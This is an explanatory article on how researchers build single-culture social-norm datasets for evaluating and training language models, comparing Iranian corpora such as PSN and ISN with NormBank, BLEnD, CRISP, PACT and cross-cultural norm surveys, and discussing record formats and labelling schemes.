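# Building Social-Norm Datasets for a Single Culture: Design Choices for Language Models and Other AI Systems

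## Social norms, norm corpora and the case for covering one culture

A social norm is an unwritten rule about behaviour that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Examples include rules about greeting elders, tipping waiters or using a phone in class. A norm corpus is a dataset of such rules in a fixed format that a program can read. Researchers build these corpora mostly to test what language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) know about the manners of a particular society, or to teach them more. Some corpora spread a modest number of questions over many countries, while others cover one society in more depth. A team covering one society must decide early what counts as a norm, a question that philosophers and social psychologists had studied extensively before computer scientists took it up.

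### What counts as a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people believe about one another. In her account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a person complies with a norm in a given type of situation because she holds two beliefs. She believes that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms (an empirical expectation), and that a sufficiently large part of the group expects her to conform and perhaps will punish her if she does not (a normative expectation). She prefers to conform only while she holds these beliefs. What counts as "sufficiently large" varies by person and by norm, and a norm can survive even if a fair number of people ignore it.

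The conditional preference distinguishes social norms from related concepts. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever others did, so this is a habit. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) separates social from moral norms by the excuses that people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "my fellow soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity. A legal norm is an explicit rule set by a state. A convention, such as the use of a particular sign language, serves each person's own interest once others have adopted it, while following a social norm often requires some sacrifice.

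In a rival account from 2013, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define a principle as a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members personally hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know that others do. In a survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Brennan's account implies that there is no norm against such tenants, while Bicchieri's implies that one could persist on mistaken beliefs alone. This difference affects how anyone compiling norms should word their questions. The same native speaker may answer "Do you approve of this?" and "Would people here approve of this?" differently, and Bicchieri's definition calls for asking about other people.

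Watching people instead of asking them can also mislead researchers. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have missed the obligation to share, which explained why they hunted alone.

Social psychologists make a related distinction between the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, and the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) showed how far the two can differ with an experiment in a hospital car park. They either littered the floor or cleaned it, put a handbill under each windscreen wiper, and secretly watched what 139 returning visitors did with the paper. On the littered floor 41% of drivers threw it down, against 11% on the clean one.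 When visitors had just seen an accomplice drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Disapproval of littering presumably stayed the same while the evidence of what other people did changed. *Behavioral contagion on social media* mentions a less contrived case, organ donation, which many people think is noble but far fewer register for.

In AI research, "norm" still covers both senses. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a rule or expectation that members of a group share, but notes that the term can also refer to the group's observed average behaviour. The ambiguity matters when a corpus gives each action a single label, because "normal" could mean that people commonly do it or only that nobody minds it.

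### What a norm corpus contains and what it is for

Each record in a norm corpus gives an action, its circumstances and a label, which is the judgement on that action in those circumstances. In one Iranian example from *PSN* (Saffari, Shafiei and Pierri, 2024), the action is a public display of affection, the setting is a park, the people are a young couple, and the label is "taboo".

Researchers can test a model on such records by hiding the labels, having the model choose one for each record, and comparing its choices with those of native speakers. The prompt may contain the task alone (zero-shot prompting) or a handful of solved examples as well (few-shot prompting); in either case the model itself stays as it was. The usual score is F1, which combines two quantities. Suppose a corpus holds 100 taboo records, and a model puts the label "taboo" on 80 records, 60 of them rightly. Its precision,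 the share of its taboo verdicts that are right, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the truly taboo records that it found, is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers calculate it for each label before averaging. The separate scores are worth reading because a high score on one label may not reflect knowledge of the culture. In the 2024 Iranian corpus, 51.5% of the records are labelled "expected", so a model that always gave that answer would score 0.68 on that label with no knowledge of Iran, and zero on the others.

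A norm corpus can also be used to test models in open conversation, which is less artificial than asking them to choose labels. Cheng and colleagues took an existing norm dataset and generated 40 prompts for each norm. Some prompts invited a violation, and some did not mention the country. They collected the models' replies, then used one language model to identify the norms relevant to each prompt and another to judge whether the reply broke them.

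A norm corpus can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples, so that its weights adjust to fit them. A team that fine-tunes on some records has to keep others back for testing, or the test will measure how well the model memorized the records.

Developers can also supply norms when the model answers a question, without changing its weights. A program searches the corpus for records that fit the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) presents a retrieval system for cultural questions that takes the region into account. Breadth matters more in a corpus used for retrieval than in one used for testing, because retrieval cannot supply a norm that the corpus lacks, while a test needs only a sample of a society's norms, provided the labels are correct.

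### From general corpora to single cultures

Social Chemistry 101, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, was the first large norm corpus in this line of work. It contains 292,000 "rules of thumb", which are short statements about everyday conduct. Annotators analysed each rule along 12 dimensions, including whether the act is good or bad, how much cultural pressure surrounds it and whether it is legal. The rules are in English and mainly reflect Western life.

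Three years later, *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) tied 155,000 norms to the settings and roles in which they hold. These circumstances could include the country, but all the annotators were in the United States, and their knowledge of customs elsewhere was uneven. One annotator, who probably knew the Cambodian custom of Pithi Srang Preah, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year. Another, who did not know the custom, marked the same behaviour as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues reasonably attribute such disagreements to differences in the annotators' models of the world, but a Cambodian annotator would have settled this one.

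Later projects covered fewer cultures and involved people from those societies. NormDial (2023) has 4,231 dialogues with norm annotations for two cultures, Chinese and American. For Iran, Hamidreza Saffari, Mohammadamin Shafiei and Francesco Pierri released Persian Social Norms (PSN) in 2024, with 1,760 norms drafted by a language model and reviewed by native speakers. *Can I Introduce My Boyfriend to My Grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) describes a reworked version, Iranian Social Norms (ISN), which has 1,699 norms in Farsi with English translations. ISN adds attributes of the person acting, such as gender or religion, and a scope label showing whether a norm is specific to Iran or holds more generally. Both Iranian corpora are meant to measure how well language models judge behaviour by Iranian standards and to give developers material for improving them.

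### The coverage argument

Saffari and colleagues argue for a separate Iranian corpus mainly by counting the items on Iran in multi-country resources. CultureAtlas, extracted from Wikipedia, has about 100 statements on Iran. GeoMLAMA has over 3,000 prompts on five cultures, but only 125 are on Iran, and the team finds them mostly general, such as whether drinking hot water is common or rare there. CulturalBench has 37 questions on Iran. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge for 16 countries or regions, has the most, at 500, but some of these concern the main Thanksgiving dish in Iran or the country's most popular Christmas song. Nowruz, the Iranian New Year, and the hijab get little or no attention.

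The Thanksgiving question looks like a by-product of the method. *BLEnD* (2024) instructed contributors to write questions about their own country's culture, in their own language and in English, and then used the questions as templates. A template that makes sense in one country can become absurd when another country's name is inserted. The guidelines also steered contributors towards questions with short, concrete answers, such as what time people tend to leave work. Such questions cover descriptive norms at best, and do not show whether anyone would disapprove of leaving earlier.

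As a matter of size the argument has weakened. In 2024 the PSN team could write that their corpus had at least 15 times as many samples as earlier culture-related datasets, with CultureAtlas and GeoMLAMA in view; against BLEnD's 500 questions, ISN is a little over three times as large. Not all of ISN is about Iran in particular, either. The makers of *TARAZ* (2026), a benchmark of short-answer questions in Persian, converted ISN's norms into questions and kept those with the label "expected" or "normal", leaving out duplicates and norms of general scope. They ended up with 535, hardly more than BLEnD supplies. (The figure understates the Iran-specific part of ISN, since it omits every taboo.)

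The argument from content is stronger. *TARAZ* uses BLEnD for everyday facts and ISN for social norms, and treats each as covering a facet of cultural competence that the other does not. The six models that Saffari and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did significantly worse on norms specific to Iran than on general ones, so a test made up mostly of norms that hold in many places would have overstated the models' knowledge of Iranian norms.

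### What a single-country corpus gives up

A dataset that covers one culture does not allow comparison between countries. BLEnD does, because it has matching questions for each country. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a language-processing competition, reports such scores. An entry called Pinetree scored 94 out of 100 on the American part and 81 on the Iranian part, while the leading entry, GUIR, scored about 99 on both. A score on ISN alone could not have revealed Pinetree's gap or GUIR's lack of one, since a low score may mean that the model knows Iran badly or that the records are hard.

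The PSN team suggested that researchers could compare Iranian norms with those in NormBank, whose labels had inspired their own. This works for comparing the norms themselves but poorly for comparing a model's scores, because different people chose and judged the actions in each dataset. ISN's scope mark is more useful for comparing scores because it separates general norms from Iran-specific ones within one corpus, with the same reviewers and format. Researchers can use it to check whether local knowledge is a model's weak point, but not whether the model serves Iranians worse than Turks or Koreans. That would require a shared test, which could include only questions that make sense in every culture.

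A deeper objection is that a country is not a culture. This follows almost directly from Bicchieri's definition, in which expectations hold within a "relevant group". Iran contains many such groups, and a village, a university and a religious family may each have expectations that the others lack. Saffari and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that neither Farsi as a language nor Persian as an ethnicity represents all of the country's diversity, and that a corpus in Farsi may miss what people in other regions and languages take for granted. This limitation matters more after the change of name from "Persian" to "Iranian", because the new name covers more people.

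Researchers usually defend using the country as the unit on grounds of convenience. Cheng and colleagues call it a "practical proxy" for cultural context, and note that researchers can widen the unit to something like Western culture or narrow it to a subculture, depending on what they want to evaluate. For some rules, the country is the right unit. The ISN team found gaps in a model's knowledge, including the rule that a woman needs her father's permission to marry. This is a legal restriction, so by Bicchieri's distinctions it is not purely a social norm, but it comes from a state's law, so the state's borders are its natural limits.

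The objection also applies to multi-country resources, which have less room for detail about each country. BLEnD has one set of questions for all of Iran. A corpus of 1,700 records on one country can at least specify whose behaviour a norm concerns. In ISN, using a phone in the classroom is "expected" for a teacher and "taboo" for a student, and a religious duty can apply to Muslims without applying to everyone. This captures differences of role and religion better than disagreement between regions, which would need reviewers from those regions. CultureAtlas does cover regions and ethnolinguistic groups within countries, but it has only about a hundred statements on Iran, so there are very few for each region or group.

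## How a record describes a norm: action, environment, context and person

Whether an Iranian may smoke depends on the place. In an example from the 2024 PSN paper, smoking is normal (that is, tolerated) in the street, taboo in a mosque and expected in a smoking room. If a record contained only the word "smoking", each of these labels would be right somewhere, so the record also has to describe the situation.

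It helps to think of a norm as a function. It takes an action *a*, an environment *e* (the place), a context *c* (further circumstances, such as the occasion) and a person *p*, and returns a label:

label = f(a, e, c, p)

With a dash for anything unspecified, the PSN example becomes:

f(smoking, street, –, –) = normal
f(smoking, mosque, –, –) = taboo
f(smoking, smoking room, –, –) = expected

The label can depend on the person as much as on the place. In an example from Saffari and colleagues, singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar in Iran is normal for men but taboo for women.

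Survey research supports giving the environment its own field. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) summarizes a survey of 90 societies in which judgements varied more between situations than between cultures. People all over the world thought listening to music on headphones was inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street.

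Some actions, however, are generally judged more appropriate than others. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, asked Americans to rate 37 behaviours in a range of common situations. Averaged over the situations, fighting scored 0.71, shouting 2.83, eating 5.95 and waving to a friend 7.11. If nearly all the records about shouting have the label "taboo", a model can do well on a test of those records by using the action alone and ignoring the rest of the record. A corpus can reveal this only if the same action appears in it with different labels.

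### Norms that change when details are added

Norms are non-monotonic, which means that one more detail about the situation can cancel a judgement that was sound without it. In monotonic reasoning, such as ordinary deductive logic, extra information never forces anyone to withdraw a conclusion. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him.

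Ziems and colleagues, who built NormBank, illustrate this with a waiter. It is typically okay to drink soda while working, and it is okay for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter who is actively working may not. In the notation above, with NormBank's labels "okay" and "unexpected":

f(drink soda, –, working, –) = okay
f(drink soda, –, –, waiter) = okay
f(drink soda, –, working, waiter) = unexpected

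A program could not derive the third line from the first two alone. Someone who knows how restaurants work has to supply it. The same is true of dancing in a hospital. A young child may dance in the waiting room, but nobody expects an adult visiting a dying relative to do so.

A record that leaves most fields empty describes a default, which holds until someone adds a detail that overrides it. "It is okay for a waiter to drink soda", for example, is true of the typical case, perhaps a waiter on a break. Delphi, an earlier system trained to judge everyday conduct, treated breathing heavily and asking people personal questions about their sex lives as inappropriate. Those are reasonable defaults, but NormBank contains situations that override them, such as athletes breathing heavily while running on a track and doctors asking those questions during routine check-ups.

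### NormBank's SCENE scheme

NormBank records each part of a situation in its own slot, using a scheme that Ziems and colleagues call SCENE (Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette). They based it on the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1959 account of social life as theatre, in which people play roles before an audience.

The scheme begins with a setting, which corresponds to the environment in a Persian record. Its 129 settings, including a bus, a lift and an amusement park, come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, and from a collection of labelled film scenes.

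Each setting can have further conditions. NormBank calls these "environment", although most of them belong to context as defined above. The 404 conditions cover matters such as crowding, noise, lighting, weather, time of day, holidays and the country. After feedback from annotators, the team added formal restrictions on who may attend or how they must behave, such as "adults only", "formal" and "sacred".

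A record also describes the people involved, by role and attribute. A role is the part someone plays in the setting, such as customer or server. To collect roles, SCENE gave GPT-3, an early large language model, unfinished phrases such as "some roles at a casino:" and kept 928 of the completions. An attribute describes the individual regardless of role, such as age bracket, gender, religion, diet, medical condition, or a passing state like dizziness. SCENE has 578 attributes. A restaurant customer's age matters more than their role for the norm on ordering wine.

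GPT-3 also generated the behaviours for each role in each setting. The team prompted it for both expected and unexpected behaviours, because it would otherwise have produced only typical ones. After cleaning and filtering, about 113 behaviours per setting remained.

A constraint is one statement about the situation, and it has four parts: a category, a name, a relation and a value. "The temperature is freezing" becomes (environment, temperature, is, freezing), and the relation can also be "is not". Annotators joined constraints with AND to describe a single situation, and joined alternative situations with OR. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected when

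(role is dentist) OR (role is patient AND behaviour is checking in)

A patient in the dentist's chair meets neither condition.

AND and OR are easy to mix up, so the team put them in the qualifying test for annotators. One question concerned eating shrimp in a restaurant, on the premise that Judaism, Hinduism, vegans and vegetarians all rule out shellfish. A candidate who wrote "unexpected when the religion is Judaism AND the religion is Hinduism AND the diet is vegan AND the diet is vegetarian" had described one very unusual diner. The four conditions need OR. For the label "okay", on the other hand, AND is correct: the diner must be not Jewish AND not Hindu AND not vegan AND not vegetarian. (This is De Morgan's law: "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B".)

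The finished resource has 155,423 norms and 408,407 constraints, an average of 2.63 per norm. The average is this high partly because annotators earned a bonus for each constraint they added. Roughly 94% of the constraints fitted SCENE's categories, and in 69% of cases the annotators found the exact value they wanted in a menu. They typed in their own value for only 9% of role constraints, but for 27% of environment constraints, 33% of attribute constraints and 59% of constraints on what else the person was doing. A team designing a smaller corpus could reasonably use a closed list for roles, but should let annotators describe concurrent activities in their own words.

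### Starting from the behaviour

In most earlier projects, annotators started from a short story or a conversation and wrote down or extracted the behaviour it called for. NormBank's annotators instead started from a setting and a behaviour, and described situations where the behaviour would be expected, others where it would be merely okay, and others where it would be unexpected.

People who start from a story tend to produce the typical norm for it. Given a café, they will mention customers drinking coffee. An annotator asked when drinking coffee in a café would be *wrong* must think harder, and may come up with a barista on shift. NormBank contains both cases, as well as a child drinking coffee in a classroom. A model that has only learned to associate coffee with cafés will misjudge the barista case, so the shortcut described earlier fails on sets of contrasting records.

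The method has drawbacks. Outside evaluators judged only about half of the human-written norms fully correct, which is low for a reference resource, and unusual situations are presumably harder to get right than typical ones. Ziems and colleagues also concede that some situations can't sensibly be reduced to constraints, because the logic is too difficult for an annotator to formulate or the list would be unwieldy.

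### Free text in PSN, fixed attributes in ISN

The Iranian corpora use a much simpler format. *Persian Social Norm Dataset*, the documentation for PSN, lists four columns for each record: norm, environment, context and label. The "norm" column holds the action. The context column is free text and can include the age, gender or social status of the people involved, the occasion, or anything else that might affect the judgement.

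In ISN the team replaced this column with demographic features. These describe only the person performing the action, and each takes its value from a fixed list:

| Attribute | Allowed values | Records that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | woman, man | 161 |
| Religion | Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Zoroastrian, not Muslim | 158 |
| Educational role | student, teacher, professor, university student | 95 |
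| Age | child, young, adult, elderly | 69 |
| Family role | 13 values, including father, daughter and grandmother | 60 |
| Family status | single, married, engaged, divorced, widowed, friend, unmarried | 43 |
| Social status | poor, middle class, wealthy | 25 |
| Ethnicity | Fars, Turk, Kurd, Arab, Baluch, Turkmen, Qashqai | 7 |

Only 522 of the 1,699 records have any of these attributes. Saffari and colleagues explain that most norms, such as the one on filming the scene of an accident, apply to everyone in the given environment. The counts in the table add up to 618, so at least 426 of the 522 records have exactly one attribute. Non-monotonic norms show up in combinations of attributes, but these are rare. One example is a record on obtaining a father's consent at a wedding ceremony, which specifies a woman who is Muslim and unmarried.

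Fixed values make the corpus easier to analyse. In free text, one record may mention "a young woman", another "a girl" and a third "a female student", and a program that counts norms for women has to recognize all three. With a gender field, it can filter by that field instead. This let the ISN team check whether models erred more often on norms about women, students or non-Muslims. Some values overlap, though. "Single" overlaps with "unmarried", and "Christian" with "not Muslim", so two reviewers could follow the rules and still describe the same person differently.

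The larger loss is information about relations between people, which many norms depend on. "Friend" is misplaced under family status because it describes a relation between two people. No combination of a man's own attributes, including that he is married, can show whether the woman he is embracing in the park is his wife. PSN's context field could show this with the words "a married couple".

Some ISN norms do involve a second person, but the records have no field for that person, who appears only in the wording of the action, as in "showing respect for elders" or "obtaining father's consent". This works well enough for a human reader or a language model, but it makes it harder for a program to replace the father with an uncle or find every norm about how people treat their elders.

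NormBank records a little more, since its annotators could add a constraint on "some OTHER PERSON's role", such as a dental hygienist. This describes who else is involved, but not whether the two people know each other.

ISN also dropped the column for the occasion and recorded some occasions, such as "wedding ceremony", as environments. When the team generated candidate norms, the list of environments they gave the language model included streets, mosques and beaches alongside Nowruz, Ramadan and Muharram, the Islamic month in which Shia Muslims mourn. A norm about eating in the street during Ramadan needs both a place and an occasion, but ISN has only one field for them. The prompt for generating candidates still asked for a context column, so the team had such details early on but then had no field for those that were neither places nor attributes of the actor.

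The two formats are compatible, and a new corpus would benefit from using both. Fixed attributes for the actor allow counting and filtering, and a free-text column can hold the relation, the occasion and anything the designers did not foresee.

### The counting problem

More fields make each record more precise, but they also multiply the number of situations that need a label. Suppose a team wants to cover a single action thoroughly. It takes the 197 environments in ISN and describes the person by three attributes with two values each: man or woman, young or old, Muslim or not. The number of cells to fill is

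197 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,576

This is almost the size of ISN, which has 1,699 records across all its actions. A second action would bring the total to 3,152. Describing a second person by the same three attributes would raise the figure for one action to 12,608. With ISN's actual lists, choosing one value from each of the eight categories gives 305,760 descriptions of a person, although many are impossible, such as a man who is a grandmother.

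When norms are non-monotonic, the team can't work out the judgement about a waiter at work by adding the separate effects of being a waiter and being at work. If the conditions acted independently, being elderly, say, would shift the judgement by the same amount in every environment. The team could then make about 200 judgements, one for each environment and one for each attribute, and calculate the rest.

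Most combinations of attributes do not need their own record. If Iranians judge filming an accident the same way no matter who does it, one record with the person left blank covers them all. A team can record these defaults and add records only for the exceptions. ISN comes close to this. Its native-speaking reviewers added records where different groups needed different labels, and others they thought relevant, and the corpus grew from 1,500 records to 1,699.

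This approach makes an empty field ambiguous. The reviewers may have considered gender and found that it made no difference, or nobody may have thought about it. Someone who uses ISN to study how norms differ between men and women therefore cannot tell which of the remaining 1,177 records are evidence of equal treatment. A mark for "considered, no difference" would fix this but would give the reviewers more work.

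### Filling a small grid completely

Another approach is to use so few actions and environments that people can judge every combination. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey behind the headphones example, did this. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 150 everyday norms, judged by 25,422 participants in 90 societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) describes how the 150 norms combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations. It also reports that the models understate the differences between societies by more than half.

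The design was already in use about fifty years before the 2023 American study, when researchers asked students at American colleges to rate 15 behaviours in 15 situations. The ratings varied mainly with the behaviour and the situation, and less with the person rating them. The psychologist Michele Gelfand later used a similar design across countries. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an account by project members, the Global Study kept her behaviours and situations, which made it possible to measure change over twenty years.

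With a complete grid, researchers can tell whether one society is more permissive than another about everything, only about kissing, or only about kissing in one place. They can compare the average of all 150 ratings, then the average for kissing over the 10 situations, and then the single cell. ISN allows this comparison only for actions that appear in several environments. If a corpus records an action only in a mosque and labels it "taboo", nobody can tell from the corpus whether Iranians object to the action itself or only to doing it there.

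A full grid limits the choice of actions, because people must be able to imagine each behaviour in each situation. The 2023 American study defines an everyday behaviour as one that is a regular habit for some people, within the ability of most, and possible almost anywhere. Talking, laughing and eating fit this definition, but distributing votive food, which ISN lists as normal for Muslims in a mosque, does not. Neither do most of the practices that make a culture distinctive. The grid also varies only the behaviour and the situation, with no separate cells for men and women or for old and young.

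The restriction also limits how widely the survey's main result applies. The survey found that situations matter more than cultures for behaviours that exist everywhere, in situations as different as a funeral and a street. A grid of weddings, religious feasts and courtship customs might well have shown larger differences between countries. For a corpus about one society, it is sensible to use a grid for a few common actions, where comparison is valuable, and to record the distinctive practices separately.

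### Multiplying scenarios by program

A program can create the missing combinations in seconds if nobody has to judge them. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a benchmark built this way. PACT tests what language models recommend when a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. At a dinner in India, for instance, the norm is to wait for the host, but a guest would rather start while the food is hot.

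Each PACT scenario has two people, an actor and a receiver, and the receiver's country determines the local norm. The actor comes from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. Each person is either younger or older and either female or male, which gives 16 combinations of age and gender for the pair. Each scenario therefore has 3 × 16 = 48 variants, and 6,640 scenarios produce 318,720 test items.

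Describing both people improves on ISN's format, because "a younger guest and an older host" is a kind of relation, and in many places a decisive one. The expansion also suits its purpose, which is to test whether a model changes its advice when only the age, gender or country changes. Borah and colleagues found that country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender.

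But the program copies the cultural expectation from the original scenario into all 48 variants, and nobody checks whether it still holds for each new pair of people, so the variants can't be counted as 48 norms. The expectation to wait until the host begins to eat probably does still hold. In one of the published examples, however, a woman from the United States is visiting a home in Afghanistan, and the norm is to wear a hijab that covers the hair before going out. Expanding this scenario as Borah and colleagues describe would produce 24 variants in which the visitor is a man, to whom the norm does not apply. Expanding ISN in this way would produce the same error wherever a norm depends on gender or religion, the two attributes that ISN's records use most often.

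### Placing a bare norm in a few concrete situations

The remaining option is to choose a handful of situations for each norm and describe them fully. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this as a step towards training a reward model, a program that scores other models' answers, in this case for cultural appropriateness. It collected 1,629 norms from three existing datasets. Most were single sentences with little or no indication of who was involved, where or when.

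For each norm, a language model wrote up to three "chronotopes", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin for a combination of time and place. Yuan and colleagues' chronotopes also specify the occasion, the relationship between the participants and the degree of privacy or formality. Each new chronotope had to differ from the earlier ones in at least two of five respects: the kind of time, the kind of place, the relationship, the occasion and the potential for a mistake. Changing only names or the weather was not enough. The model then turned each chronotope into a short story with a question about what the main character should do, without mentioning the norm.

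One of the stories is set at a farewell in a German workplace, where the norm is to open a gift on receiving it. The reader has to infer from the situation that it would be wrong to thank everyone warmly and open the gift later in private.

After automatic checks, 4,430 stories remained, or about 2.7 for each norm that had at least one. Iran accounts for 81 norms and 217 stories. The number of stories grows in proportion to the number of norms, so this avoids the counting problem. The relationship between the people, which ISN's attributes cannot express, also has its own entry.

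CRISP lacks contrasting cases because its instructions require every new situation to be one in which the same norm applies. Three stories about opening gifts in Germany can show whether a model recognizes the norm in an office, at a birthday party and on a visit to a friend's parents, but none of them shows when it would be better to leave the gift wrapped. NormBank's annotators kept the behaviour fixed and looked for situations that changed the label. A team with a limited budget could combine the two methods by writing two situations in which the norm holds and one in which it does not, then asking native speakers to label all three.

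## How norms are labelled, and how a corpus marks what is specific to a culture

In a test the model has to supply the label, so the definitions of the labels decide what the test measures. The Iranian corpora use three labels, which their makers modelled on NormBank's:

| PSN and ISN | NormBank |
|---|---|
| Expected: "widely accepted and aligned with cultural norms in Iran" | Expected: "required by duty or anticipated with high probability" |
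| Normal: "tolerated and permissible but not necessarily common or preferred" | Okay: "permitted or anticipated with moderate probability" |
| Taboo: uncommon, atypical and contrary to "prevalent cultural norms in Iran" | Unexpected: "forbidden, stigmatized, taboo, or otherwise anticipated with very low probability" |

Ziems and colleagues used the word "expected" because they wanted to describe regularities in social life rather than what people ought to do. In their qualifying test for annotators, carrying a gun on an aeroplane can be "expected" (presumably of an air marshal), but reading a book there is not "expected" of a passenger, even though many passengers read. No behaviour can be both "expected" and "okay" in the same situation.

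Saffari and colleagues wanted to balance detail and simplicity. They thought that two labels, such as "common" and "uncommon", would oversimplify Iranian culture, while a longer scale would make the labels ambiguous. They also considered the language model that drafted the norms, because they found that words like "expected" and "taboo" helped such models produce more accurate output.

These are good reasons for having a middle label. Without one, tipping restaurant staff, which PSN labels normal, would have to be either expected or taboo. The team also reports that three levels gave more consistent annotations than the alternatives, but consistency doesn't show that the labels measure a single thing, because two reviewers who both treat rare acts as forbidden would still agree.

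### Frequency and approval in one label

Each of NormBank's definitions joins two criteria with "or". One concerns obligation (must, may or must not a person do this?) and the other concerns probability. The Iranian definitions combine the same two less openly: "expected" is about acceptance, while "taboo" starts with rarity and only then mentions conflict with norms. Usually the criteria agree, because people mostly do what others approve of. In cases like these they don't, as ISN's labels show:

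| Act | Label by frequency alone | Label by approval alone |
|---|---|---|
| Registering as an organ donor (rare, admired) | Taboo | Expected |
| Jumping a queue where most people do it (common, disliked) | Expected | Taboo |
| Wearing odd socks (rare, and nobody minds) | Taboo | Normal |

*Behavioral contagion on social media* gives organ donation as an example of an act that is more admired than practised. Neither ISN nor NormBank has a good label for it. In ISN, "taboo" fits how uncommon donation is, but donation contradicts no norm. "Normal" would mean that people merely tolerate it. "Expected" fits the approval, but a reader would take it to mean that most people register. A NormBank annotator could justify "okay", because people may do it, or "unexpected", because few do.

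At least one ISN record has this problem. It labels Muslims distributing votive food (given away to fulfil a vow) in a mosque as "normal", defined as a practice that Iranians tolerate but do not necessarily prefer, which is a weak description of a pious gift.

The team knew that a common norm may not be a good one, and when they prompted Claude for candidate norms, they asked it to include those that "may not be good" but are "common/expected". The slash makes the two words synonyms, so Claude could label a widespread but disliked habit "expected", although the definition requires wide acceptance. In one of the prompts they later used to test models, Saffari and colleagues shortened the definition of "taboo" to "Uncommon, atypical". A model that took this wording literally would label organ donation taboo, and its answer would count as wrong if the reviewers had judged the norm by approval.

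NormBank's released data have a similar flaw, because they replace the word "unexpected" with "taboo". They therefore label a preschooler's request for a croissant in a café as taboo. The annotator probably meant only that small children rarely order for themselves, but a model trained on the data learns that they are forbidden to.

One could defend the mixed label on the grounds that people also mix the two ideas. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review of research on how people learn and follow norms, describes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group commonly listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries rated how common and how justifiable questionable acts were, such as paying cash to avoid tax, and the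 two ratings rose together. *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence*, an article about the word "normal" in medicine, cites the psychologists Bear and Knobe, who found that people merge statistical and prescriptive information into a single notion of what is normal.

This evidence weakens the case for the scheme more than it supports it. If reviewers blend frequency with approval, each may weigh the two differently, and nobody can recover those weights from the label. The word "normal" adds to the confusion because it ordinarily suggests that an act is common, whereas in ISN it covers acts that need not be. This ambiguity may help explain why "normal" is the hardest label for models.

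### Two questions, a scale or a show of hands

One remedy is to ask reviewers separately, for each record, how common the behaviour is in their culture and what people there would think of someone who did it. Reviewers would then label organ donation as rare and admired, and queue-jumping as common and disliked.

The wording of a question can change the answers considerably. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of labelling whether an item, such as a meal or a pet, broke a given code. Some participants answered factual questions about the item, and the researchers worked out from the answers whether it broke the code. Others judged directly whether it did. Each item had 20 labellers per condition. The share whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments,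 and by up to 20 for meals and pets. These figures do not carry over to norm corpora, because the factual questions did not ask how common anything was. They suggest, though, that a team should not expect questions about facts and questions about norms to give the same labels.

Asking two questions doubles the reviewers' work, and the answers may still influence each other, as the European ratings show. With three possible answers to each question, there are also nine combinations. ISN's 1,699 records would average about 189 per combination, but some combinations would have too few for a reliable test.

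Graded ratings replace the levels with a scale. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) uses American ratings of 555 scenarios, each of them a behaviour in a particular situation. Participants rated each from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The precision of such an average depends on the spread of individual ratings, *s*, and the number of raters, *n*:

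standard error = s / √n

The median standard error was 0.32. With 40 raters, this implies that the ratings of a scenario typically had a standard deviation of about two points (0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0). The mean ratings of two scenarios have to differ by roughly 0.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Halving that margin would take four times as many raters.

A scale can capture differences of degree that three labels miss. People in two societies may both call loud laughter in a restaurant "normal", although one society barely tolerates it and the other enjoys it. Eriksson and colleagues needed this finer measure to show that four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were poor at predicting which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, the models' estimates correlated with the survey results across 90 societies at only 0.23 to 0.33.

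Their survey also asked whether anything was wrong with each behaviour and, if so, whether it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The label "taboo" alone doesn't record these reasons. The models identified cultural differences best for behaviours that respondents found vulgar, such as kissing and flirting, which the team could discover only because the survey had recorded the reasons.

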